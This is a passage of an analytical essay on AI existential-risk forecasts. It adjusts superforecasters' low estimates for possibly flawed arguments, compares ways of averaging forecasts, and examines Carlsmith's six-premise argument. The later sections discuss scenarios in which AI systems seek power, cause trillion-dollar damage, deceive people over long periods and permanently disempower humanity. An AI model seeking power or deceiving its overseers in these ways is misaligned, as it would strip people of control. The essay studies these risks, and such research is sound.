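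If the model is flawed, people are left with the probability they held before they saw it. For an election they know nothing about, that is about 50%, which is why doubt about the model lowers the probability so much. In a lottery with a billion players, though, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion before anyone makes an elaborate argument, and a mistake about how the lottery works is as likely to hurt him as to help him.

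This limits how much any single argument can reassure people. Suppose an argument would make a catastrophe impossible if it were sound, but has a 1% chance of being flawed. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at *q* should now put it at

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × *q* = *q* / 100.

An argument that deserves 99% confidence can therefore lower the risk estimate by a factor of 100 at most, however small a probability the argument itself gives. Someone who would put AI existential catastrophe at 20% without the skeptics' arguments, and is 90% sure of those arguments, can't go below 2%. To reach 0.12%, that person would have to be at least 99.4% sure of them.

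A skeptic could reply that 20% is the wrong starting point. On the slow-change view, people should start from humanity's long record of survival, which makes the case more like the lottery than the election. If that record already makes the risk very low, a flaw in a further argument for safety won't raise it much. So the two sides may agree about the formula but disagree about how high the risk would be if the reassuring arguments failed.

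Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives a version of the argument that applies more directly to AI. He points out that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis has a hidden crucial flaw may easily be larger. If the catastrophe would also be fairly likely given such a flaw, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Bostrom thinks this often happens with new technologies and complex social dynamics, and AI risk involves both.

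### The skeptics' 0.12%

Nobody seems to have published a calculation that applies the formula to the superforecasters' AI forecasts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses their 0.38% for a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) prefers the XPT superforecasters' estimates to the domain experts', although its author admits to lacking the expertise to judge the arguments independently. The choice matters a lot there because the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 143 times as high. In the forum discussion *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, one participant doubts that superforecasters who give figures like 0.12% are answering the actual question, but makes no calculation.

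The calculations that follow are therefore new, and their flaw rates are assumptions. They treat the skeptics' median as though it came from one argument. Suppose that argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the risk of existential catastrophe would then be 20%, the concerned group's median. The total is

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.108%,

or about 2.1%, nearly 18 times the skeptics' figure. If the risk after a flaw is only 1%, the total is

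0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.208%,

or about 0.21%, less than twice their figure. The flaw rate is the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about what happens if the argument fails. Other assumptions give these totals:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total if the risk is then 1% | Total if it is then 5% | Total if it is then 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
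| 1% | 0.13% | 0.17% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 0.21% | 0.61% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 0.38% | 1.6% | 6.1% |

The forecast depends on both how likely the skeptics' reasoning is to be flawed and how high the risk is if it is. Someone who thinks the skeptics are quite likely to be wrong can therefore end up with about the same low number as someone who trusts them more. A 30% chance of a flaw, with a 1% risk if there is one, gives 0.38%, while a 1% chance of a flaw with a 20% risk gives 0.32%.

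The 20% figure needs its own defence. If the argument about remote survivors failed, for example, the skeptics would still doubt that AI would become powerful enough this century. Adopting the concerned group's 20% means assuming that those doubts would fail too. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects more generally to giving a disputed claim a probability of 1% or so without arguing for that number.

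But leaving out the second half of the formula means assuming that a flawed argument carries no risk, and that assumption also needs defending. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned of the danger had no large set of trials to draw on either. The paper argues that when people can't avoid a choice, they have to use rough probabilities from qualitative expert judgement.

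The same calculation works for the XPT's 0.38%, but the risk assumed if the argument is flawed must then be a risk of extinction. With the AI experts' median of 3% and a 10% chance of a flaw, the total is about 0.64%. This increase is much smaller than the one from 0.12% to 2.1%, mainly because the experts in the XPT were less worried than the concerned group.

Scrutiny can also lower the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors recommend having one team assess a risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the two criticising each other in turn. FRI's 2023 project was similar, and the skeptics' forecast barely moved after eight weeks of criticism. That is some reason to think their argument had no obvious flaw that the other side could demonstrate. It is weaker evidence against flaws that neither side noticed. Ord and his co-authors' other checks, such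 as comparing predictions with smaller and more frequent disasters, are hard to apply to AI extinction.

### Why a few tenths of one percent is a harder case

When the stated risk is one in a billion, very rough guesses are good enough. In the paper's example, even if the flaw rate and the risk after a flaw were both ten times too high, the corrected figure would still be about ten times the stated one. But if both guesses in the 2.1% calculation were ten times too high, the total would be 0.14%, hardly different from the skeptics' 0.12%.

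The flaw rates that worked for one in a billion also don't change the skeptics' forecast much. With a flaw rate of one in 1,000, the forecast would rise from 0.12% to only 0.22%, even if catastrophe were certain whenever the argument was flawed. To double the forecast, the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument would have to be about 12% with a flaw rate of 1%, or about 1.3% with a flaw rate of 10%. These numbers are believable, but they are judgements about AI, and a skeptic could reasonably give lower ones.

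A probability of one in a billion also usually comes from a calculation, whereas the skeptics' forecasts were personal judgements that may already allow for being wrong. Someone who is 99% sure that AI poses no existential risk this century, and would put the risk at 12% if that belief is wrong, arrives at an overall risk of 0.12%. Adjusting that forecast again for possible error would count the same doubt twice.

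Doubts about the method itself matter more here as well. Ord and his co-authors consider a 90% chance that their own argument is flawed and people should take safety reports at face value. The remaining 10% would still raise one in a billion to about one in ten million, a hundredfold increase. With the same doubt, the skeptics' forecast would rise from 0.12% to

0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 2.108% ≈ 0.32%,

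which is less than three times as high.

The correction also affects decisions differently when the original forecast is higher. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means eight expected deaths, and correcting it to one in a million makes that 8,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% already means about 30 million expected deaths. For the many skeptics who already found their own forecasts worrying, a correction to 2% would mainly be a reason to give AI more attention relative to other dangers.

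## The case against adding a discount

Raising a forecast from 0.12% to 2% because its reasoning might be flawed makes sense only if the 0.12% doesn't already allow for flaws. Defenders of the low forecasts can argue that it does. They can also argue that the same adjustment would lower the high forecasts, and that the two sides will never agree on how high the risk would be if the reasoning were wrong. Finally, they can argue that routinely raising small probabilities leads to absurd results if applied to every imaginable disaster.

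### Counting the same doubt twice

Superforecasters usually weigh several arguments, how similar predictions have turned out, and their own past mistakes. Their forecasts may therefore already allow for error, in which case a further discount would count the same doubt twice.

Some evidence suggests that the forecasters left room for doubt. Many of the skeptics found their own numbers worryingly high, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many people in both groups stressed that they had no confident predictions about the distant future. The XPT participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion among the various dangers. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave AI the largest share in every answer except their final one about the $50 billion, when they put nuclear risk first. People who had dismissed the risk from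 AI would be unlikely to do that. But Hadshar suggests that they may have favoured AI because they thought work on it was underfunded, so their choices don't show how much doubt their forecasts contain.

A better test is to ask each forecaster for three numbers: how confident they are in their main reasons, the risk if those reasons are right, and the risk if they are wrong. Someone who answers 95%, 0.02% and 2% should forecast

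0.95 × 0.02% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.12%.

If that is the number they gave, it needs no correction. If they gave 0.02%, they left out their own doubt.

FRI's survey after the XPT came close to this test. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% risk of extinction if it arrived. Multiplying the two gives 0.13%, which is below the same group's 0.225% forecast for AI extinction by 2100. Multiplying medians is only a rough check, but it gives no sign that the typical superforecaster forgot to allow for early AGI.

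### How the choice of average changes the answer

Even if every forecaster allows for doubt, the group's median may not reflect it. For example, if five forecasters gave 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 20%, the median would be the middle forecast, 0.2%, while the mean would be 4.3%.

A third kind of average, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability to odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4 and 0.2% becomes 1 to 499. It then multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which here gives about 1 to 288, or 0.35%. The three averages respond differently when one forecast changes.

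| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.35% |
| Highest falls from 20% to 2% | 0.2% | 0.66% | 0.21% |
| Lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 0.14% |

Neither change affects the median. The mean depends mostly on the most worried person's forecast, and the geometric mean is sensitive to very high and very low forecasts.

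Taking the mean already makes a kind of correction for flawed arguments. It gives each of the five forecasters a one-in-five chance of being right, so the 20% forecast adds four percentage points. It would add the same amount if the other four forecasters shared an argument that had a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk were 20% if the argument failed. Someone who uses the mean should therefore be careful about making another such correction.

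The choice between median and mean also matters for the real forecasts. The 11 skeptics in the 2023 project had a final median of 0.12% and a mean of 0.46%, almost four times as high. Their highest forecast, 2%, accounts for about 0.18 percentage points of that mean. The mean reflects doubts that some of the skeptics expressed, without drawing on the concerned group.

FRI reports the XPT forecasts mainly as medians, and its later results partly support that choice. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the participants' median answer was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation on short-run questions. But the finding compares the median with individuals, not with other averages, and many of those questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. An average unaffected by a worried minority will score well on such questions, whether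 or not the minority had good reasons to worry.

The geometric mean has its own weakness when forecasts are close to zero, because a single forecast of exactly 0% makes the whole average zero. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) dealt with a similar problem in superforecasters' answers about world events by replacing every 0% with 0.1%. That is harmless for an election, but for AI extinction by 2030 it would replace a zero with a figure 1,000 times the superforecasters' median.

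Some research on combining forecasts suggests that the group's number should be even lower. If several advisers with different evidence each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. Tetlock found that pushing combined forecasts further from 50%, which he calls extremizing, improved accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) applies the idea to AI. If ten essays using different sources all gave transformative AGI a 20% chance within 20 years, a reader who trusted them equally might reasonably lower the estimate to 10% or even 7%.

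The same reasoning could take the XPT figure very low. Extremizing often means raising the odds to a power, and the power that turns 20% into 10% would turn 0.38% into about 0.015%. But the XPT participants spent months sharing arguments, so 88 similar forecasts contain far less than 88 separate pieces of evidence. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%. That evidence is a poor basis for cutting a forecast already below 1% by a factor of about 26.

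### Arguments for danger can fail too

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. A skeptic can add that the argument for AI catastrophe deserves more doubt than the argument against it, because it has more steps and less evidence for each one.

Suppose that the skeptics' argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, that the concerned group's has a 40% chance, and that if either fails, the other group's median is right. The skeptics' 0.12% again becomes about 2.1%, and the concerned group's 20% becomes

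0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0.12% ≈ 12.0%.

Allowing for flawed arguments raises the low forecast by two percentage points and lowers the high one by eight. Someone who gave the two groups equal weight would therefore lower their estimate of the risk from about 10.1% to about 7.1%.

The XPT gives some reason to doubt the high forecasts. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. They think this is consistent with people looking for confirming evidence when they run little risk of being embarrassed by events. A reader of FRI's summary of the 2023 project similarly worried that if the concerned group trusts arguments with many steps only when the subject is AI, this could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

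All this is a good reason to correct both sides, but a mistake in the concerned group's argument wouldn't justify the skeptics' 0.12%. A government that planned on 0.12% would still be using a number that rises about eighteenfold under these assumptions, while the concerned group's number falls by less than half. Karger and colleagues' explanation could also apply to the skeptics, who have just as little to fear from events before 2100.

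The symmetry is most useful as a check on one-sided caution. Someone who asks whether the skeptics are wrong, but never whether the concerned group is, will end up too worried even if each calculation is careful.

### What risk remains if the argument fails

If an argument is worthless, people fall back on their prior, the probability they held before considering it. The skeptics base theirs on slow change, while the concerned group bases theirs on the fate of less intelligent species. A skeptic can therefore fairly complain that assuming a 20% risk if their argument is flawed means accepting the other side's conclusion in the name of humility. Ord and his co-authors admitted that few people would claim to know the equivalent figure even for the Large Hadron Collider.

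But the skeptics can supply their own number instead of borrowing one. For example, when FRI told superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, they put the risk at 1%. That is roughly their estimate of the risk if their doubts about AGI arriving by then turn out to be wrong. It is far below 20% because their other reasons for doubt still applied. The XPT's experts gave 6% on the same question. A forecaster who loses one reason for doubt doesn't go all the way back to a prior, unless the other reasons depended on it.

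If the whole case fails at once, a forecaster who isn't sure which prior is right can give each of them some weight. Suppose the slow-change prior implies a 0.1% risk and the comparison with other species implies 20%. A forecaster who gives the second comparison a 20% chance of being the right one has a mixed prior of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.08%.

If the skeptics' argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, their 0.12% estimate then rises to about 0.52%. A more confident skeptic, who gives the second comparison only a 1% chance, has a mixed prior of about 0.3% and ends up at 0.14%. The two sides still disagree about priors, but they can at least see that disagreement in the weights they give each comparison.

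Skeptics have some reason not to give the other comparison a weight near zero. According to the same discussion under FRI's summary, both groups listed, among the concerned side's best points, that base rates are harder to use for unprecedented events when it is unclear which past events to compare them with. A skeptic who accepts this can still think slow change is the better guide, but can't easily justify being nearly certain of it. However, this doesn't show that the weight should be 20%.

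### Why a universal minimum fails

Forecasters could avoid these judgements by never putting a possible cause of extinction below, say, 0.5%, on the grounds that people are wrong at least that often. But this rule can't be applied consistently. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios in which different causes end humanity, and at most one of them can happen. At 0.5% each, their probabilities add up to 500%, when the total can't exceed 100%. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% brings the total to 100%, which makes extinction certain.

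The answer would also depend on how finely someone divided the possibilities. "AI causes extinction" would get at least 0.5%. If someone split it into extinction by pathogen, heat, loss of oxygen and seven other methods, the ten together would get at least 5%, although the danger had not changed.

The rule gives odd results even with a short list. FRI asked about five causes of extinction by 2100: AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens, and non-human causes such as asteroids. A minimum of 0.5% for each adds up to at least 2.5% if an extinction can have only one of these causes, but the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%. The minimum would also raise their figure for non-human causes, 0.0043%, more than a hundredfold, even though a long geological record supports the lower figure.

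Ord and his co-authors don't propose a universal minimum, and their paper contains two reasons to reject one. They cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. They also consider whether their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil, since no one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out.

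AI differs from the pencil because developers are trying to build systems that do most mental work better than people, and even the skeptics expected them to succeed by 2100. If an argument for AI's safety fails, things could go badly in specific ways. That justifies a correction for AI without requiring one for every scenario somebody can describe.

The total still limits how large the corrections can be. A forecaster could give 2% to AI, 0.5% to each of three other scenarios, and 0.1% to the remaining 996 combined. Each of those 996 would get about one in a million on average, and the total would be 3.6%. To give AI more, the forecaster would have to lower the probability of survival or of another scenario, and say which and why.

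### Reporting the evidence separately

Another option is to leave the probability unchanged and report how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is 100% minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

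Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. A person who estimates from the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

In general, let *C* be the evidence for a catastrophe, *N* the evidence against it, and *I* the ignorance that remains, with all three adding up to 1. Then belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and Lohn calculates the probability as

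*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*).

For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6. The formula makes it possible for two people to give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. These two invented forecasters both say 0.38%:

| Forecaster | Evidence for (belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.38% | 99.62% | 0% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
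| Poorly informed | 0.038% | 9.962% | 90% | 0.38% | 90.038% |

The first has strong evidence that AI won't cause extinction, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. A government would probably want to know how little evidence the second has before relying on the forecast.

Lohn also shows that the two groups in FRI's 2023 project could have had the same belief. A belief of 0.05% gives a probability of 0.1%, the skeptics' starting median, if the evidence against catastrophe is 49.95%. The same belief gives 25%, the concerned group's starting median, if the evidence against is only 0.15%. The groups would then agree on the case for danger but disagree about the case for safety and how much they didn't know. Lohn doesn't claim this happened. Judging by their arguments, the groups probably differed in belief as well, but nobody asked them for these measures.

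The method doesn't escape the dispute about priors. Dividing *C* by *C* + *N* leaves out the ignorance altogether, which amounts to assuming that the unseen sides of the die resemble the visible ones. Someone could instead spread the ignorance according to a prior *r*, so that

*p* = *C* + *I* × *r*.

The poorly informed forecaster's probability is 0.38% with a prior of 0.38% and about 18% with a prior of 20%. The well-informed forecaster's probability is 0.38% with either prior. So the measures show when the choice of prior matters, but not which prior is right.

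Combining several experts' judgments is harder still. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If they represent evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this variety of results an important shortcoming, and warns that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. The practical recommendation is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

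### Correcting one forecast at a time

A fixed minimum fails because, applied to 1,000 scenarios, it adds up to an implausibly high total. A fixed multiplier, such as doubling every low forecast, does little better, because some forecasts already allow for flaws in their reasoning and because the risk if an argument is flawed differs from one argument to another. Someone can still correct a particular forecast if they say how likely the flaw is, what the risk would be if it exists, and why the forecaster hadn't already allowed for it. They should be willing to correct the concerned group's 20% forecast in the same way.

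The last of those conditions is the hardest to meet for the skeptics' 0.12%, because FRI published their forecasts but didn't ask how much of each was an allowance for error. The mean of 0.46% is a reasonable starting point because it reflects the doubts of the more worried skeptics. Any further increase should account for mistakes all 11 could have shared, such as a wrong assumption about how fast AI becomes dangerous.

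## Which arguments the low number depends on

A mistake that all 11 skeptics made would matter most if all their reasons depended on it. If they had several unconnected reasons for a low forecast, a flaw in one might hardly change the number. The right correction therefore depends on which arguments, if removed, would make the forecast much higher.

### How arguments combine

Suppose a skeptic has three arguments, and any one of them, if sound, is enough to keep the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. Each has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flaw in one makes a flaw in the others no more likely. The risk rises only if all three fail, which has a one in 1,000 chance. If it is then 20%, the concerned group's median, the formula from Ord and colleagues gives

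0.999 × 0.12% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.14%.

Suppose instead that all three arguments depend on the same premise, for example that people will have decades to adapt to any new technology. If that premise has a 10% chance of being false, and the arguments have no other weakness, they all fail together. The total is then 2.1%, the same as for a single argument and 15 times as high as when the three fail independently, even though each argument is just as reliable as before.

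A small shared weakness has a large effect. Suppose each argument still has a 10% chance of failing, but there is a 2% chance that all three fail together because of a false premise. The total is about 0.53%, and nearly all of the increase comes from that 2%. Adding a fourth and fifth argument with the same premise would barely lower the total.

Other arguments make a catastrophe less likely without being enough on their own. To bring the risk down from 20% to 0.12%, a skeptic has to divide it by about 167. Three equally strong arguments could do this if each divided it by about 5.5. If one failed, the risk would be 0.66%, and if two failed, it would be 3.6%. With an independent 10% chance of a flaw in each, the average over all the possibilities is

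0.12% × (0.9 + 0.1 × 5.5)³ ≈ 0.37%.

The total is higher if the low number depends mostly on one argument. The table compares these cases, using a 10% chance of a flaw throughout.

| How the three arguments combine | Risk after one failure | Total, allowing for flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| Each divides the risk by about 5.5 | 0.66% | 0.37% |
| One divides it by about 42, the others by 2 each | 5% if the strong one fails, 0.24% if a weak one does | 0.74% |
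| All depend on one premise | 20% if the premise is false | 2.1% |

Most of the main arguments in the XPT rationales reduce the risk by some factor. If dangerous AI comes late, fewer of the years before 2100 are dangerous. If people respond well, they prevent some of the disasters in those years, and if remote groups survive, some of the remaining disasters don't end in extinction. A forecaster can estimate how much each argument lowers the forecast by assuming the argument is wrong and forecasting again. Several projects have asked superforecasters for roughly this kind of forecast.

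### If AGI comes early

In its survey after the XPT, FRI asked participants to forecast extinction assuming that AGI would exist by 2070, and also assuming that transformative AI would exist by then. Hadshar gives the medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 experts who answered.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
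| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' forecast became about 4.4 times as high when they assumed early AGI, so their low number depends partly on the argument that AGI will come late. But that argument can't be the main reason they disagreed with the experts, whose forecast was about nine times theirs before the assumption and still six times theirs after it.

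The comparison may exaggerate the effect of early AGI, because the 0.225% is for extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up questions were about human extinction without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%. People who had just been told to assume AGI probably had AI in mind, but if some of them included nuclear war or a pandemic, the AI risk they expected after early AGI was below 1%.

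The 0.225% also already includes some chance that AGI comes early. The superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was 13%. If *r* is the risk of extinction by 2100 when AGI has not arrived by 2070, then

0.225% = 0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × *r*,

which makes *r* about 0.11%. These are medians from a group, so this is only a rough reconstruction of what a typical member believed.

Someone who wants to allow for a mistake about timing can replace the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI by 2070 with a higher figure and redo the sum. With a 50% chance, the result is about 0.55%, and with a 90% chance it is about 0.91%. If AGI by 2070 were certain, it would be 1%, the superforecasters' own figure for that case. This method is better than, for example, giving the late-arrival argument a 10% chance of being wrong and averaging 0.225% with 1% on that basis. That average comes to 0.30%, but it counts early AGI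 twice, because the 0.225% already includes the 13% chance.

Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk by 2200 at 3%, with two of those three percentage points after 2100, while the experts put only one of their seven points after 2100. The superforecasters apparently expected the danger to grow slowly even once AGI existed. If all of the risk they forecast fell before 2100, their forecast for this century, still assuming AGI by 2070, would be 3% instead of 1%. Expecting slow change after AGI therefore lowers their forecast by a factor of up to three, not much less than expecting AGI to arrive late does.

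The skeptics in the 2023 project relied even less on the argument that powerful AI will arrive late, at least if "powerful" means able to do most mental work. They put the chance of such AI arriving by 2100 at 90%. If nearly all the extinction risk they forecast came from worlds with such AI, assuming that it will arrive by then would raise their forecast only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Yet timing was one of the arguments the skeptics mentioned most. In the end-of-project survey answers Rosenberg and colleagues quote, five skeptics said that AGI or the danger from it would take longer than the concerned group thought, while only two named the difficulty of killing everyone. One of the five, Flint, wrote that AI would first need "major physical penetration in our lives", which is a much later stage than being good at mental work.

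### If a disaster left no survivors

Nobody asked the XPT superforecasters to assume that AI could reach everyone, so the closest available evidence is how their forecasts of AI extinction compare with their forecasts of AI catastrophe. Their median for extinction is about 18% of their median for catastrophe by 2100, 4% by 2050 and 1% by 2030. The experts' figures are 25%, 22% and 6%. The superforecasters therefore seem to have expected survivors after most AI catastrophes, but with less confidence for those late in the century.

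The superforecasters were much more confident that some people would survive other disasters. In Hadshar's figures, their median forecast for extinction by 2100 is about 2% of their median for catastrophe when the cause is nuclear war, and just over 1% when it is engineered pathogens. They evidently found the argument about remote people weaker when the cause was AI.

Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, as three imaginary forecasters show:

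| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Second | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| Third | 10% | 0.4% | 4% |

The median forecast is 2% for catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction, so the ratio of the medians is 20%. But none of the three forecasters thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of ending in extinction, and the median of their individual answers is 4%. The real ratio of 18% could be just as far from what a typical superforecaster believed.

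The superforecasters' 2.13% forecast for AI catastrophe suggests a limit on how much higher their 0.38% extinction forecast could be. If every AI catastrophe killed everyone, the two forecasts would be equal, and the extinction forecast would be about 5.6 times as high as it is. This assumption is extreme, because it would count a disaster that killed 15% of humanity as extinction. In a stricter comparison from 2023, the skeptics thought AI killing more than 60% of people was about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe.

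The same forecasts show that the two groups disagreed partly about what would happen to the survivors of an AI disaster. The concerned group's median was about 167 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but 32 times for AI killing more than 60% of people. The remaining factor of about five comes from what the groups expected after a disaster on that scale. The definitions don't match exactly, since an economic collapse can count as an existential catastrophe without so many deaths.

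### Events that would raise the forecast

An event that would prove an argument wrong is the clearest test of whether a forecaster relies on it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of AI extinction. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and had eight superforecasters rate the most promising. All eight had taken part in the 2023 project, though one was not officially a superforecaster but had a comparable record. The eight gave an average forecast of 0.25% for AI extinction by 2100.

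As in the 2023 project, they forecast each event and then extinction if it happened. Dividing that second forecast by their original one gives a multiplier. These are the averages for the events that bear most directly on the skeptics' arguments:

| Event | Average chance | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Experts judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical | 39% | 1.9 |
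| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts think alignment is very hard, and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | 1.3 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response fails to reduce the danger | 6% | 23 |

The first row is more evidence that the skeptics' low forecasts didn't depend on AI arriving late. They thought AI was slightly more likely than not to match human intelligence by 2040, and on average their forecast would stay the same if it did. The third row is surprising because the superforecasters' forecasts rose only 1.3-fold on average in a world where much of the hoped-for response has failed. The forecasts of five concerned experts rose about fourfold. A failure to prepare apparently worried the superforecasters much less than a failure to act after AI had killed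 a million people.

But the 23 is an average over seven people, and McCaslin and colleagues say that one strong opinion produced much of it. The same problem is clearer for another event, in which AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster's estimate rose 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%, and the other seven estimates changed little on average, yet the overall multiplier was 13. So the table shows that at least one forecaster relied heavily on people responding well to a disaster, but not that most of them did.

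Several arguments could fail at once. McCaslin and colleagues tested something close to this by asking the superforecasters about every combination of four events: the million deaths, the cheap pathogens, the AI that sought power, and the AI systems that restricted people's lives. By then, the average extinction forecast of the seven who answered had risen to 0.94%, partly because one of them had gone from 1% to 4.2%. That average would rise to about 10%, or 10.7 times as high, if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

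That 10% comes from skeptical superforecasters, so someone can correct their forecast without using the concerned group's 20%. Using the 10% in the earlier calculation for three arguments with one shared premise gives a total of about 1.1% instead of 2.1%. However, the 10% is for extinction, while the 20% is for existential catastrophe. The four events are also alarming in themselves, whereas a flaw in an argument could go unnoticed for years.

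### Carlsmith's six premises

Another way to find which arguments the low number depends on is to divide the case for danger into steps and see which ones superforecasters reject. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment Inc., the company that designates official superforecasters, $231,000 to have superforecasters review a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report, which concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

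Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed the report separately in September 2022. They then moved to a shared platform, where they could question one another and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters added theirs. After a final round in May 2023, the median of everyone's latest forecasts became the group's answer.

The report's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all are true. In each row, the last column of the table shows what the superforecasters' product would be if they accepted Carlsmith's figure for that row's premise and kept their own for the other five.

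| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Their product with Carlsmith's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems affordably | 65% | 80% | 0.17% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 0.19% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% | 0.14% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 0.54% |
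| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 1.7% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.50% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives about 5%, which is also his overall estimate. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.21%, although their median for the overall risk was 1%.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their figures imply a 42% chance that by 2070 people will be able to build these systems and will want to, and that safe ones will be much harder to make, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's figures. Their lower overall estimate therefore can't be explained by an expectation that AI will arrive late or that alignment will be easy. They gave roughly a 10% chance that the first four premises would all hold, which would mean AI doing a trillion dollars of damage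 in pursuit of power.

The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on the fifth premise. He thought such failures had a 40% chance of leading to a permanent loss of human power, and they gave 5%. Using his figure would make the product of their probabilities eight times as high, a much larger increase than changing any other premise would cause. The superforecasters seem to have expected governments and armies to respond. A trillion dollars is about 1% of a year's world output, so a disaster could do that much damage and still leave them able to do so.

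Some earlier reviewers of the report were similarly optimistic. One, who put the overall risk at 0.5%, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily because power would be spread across many different AIs and organisations, and because other AIs, better computer security and control over computing hardware would help. This reviewer made exceptions for a sudden jump in AI's abilities and for many AIs deceiving people in the same way over a long period. Another, who put the risk at 2%, expected smaller accidents to act as warnings. A pessimistic reviewer, who put it at 65%, thought there were many ways useful warnings might never come, doubted that civilisation would respond adequately, and gave the fifth premise a 95% probability.

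So the optimistic answer to the fifth premise depends on AI becoming dangerous slowly enough for people to learn from its failures.

The sixth premise is that it would be an existential catastrophe for humans to lose power permanently. Unlike the other premises, it depends partly on what makes a future good. Someone might think that AIs could create a valuable civilisation, or that people could live well without being in charge. Carlsmith has said that the role of values makes him less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on this premise. A reader who considers any permanent loss of human power unacceptable can leave it out, and the product of the superforecasters' probabilities for the other five premises is then 0.52%.

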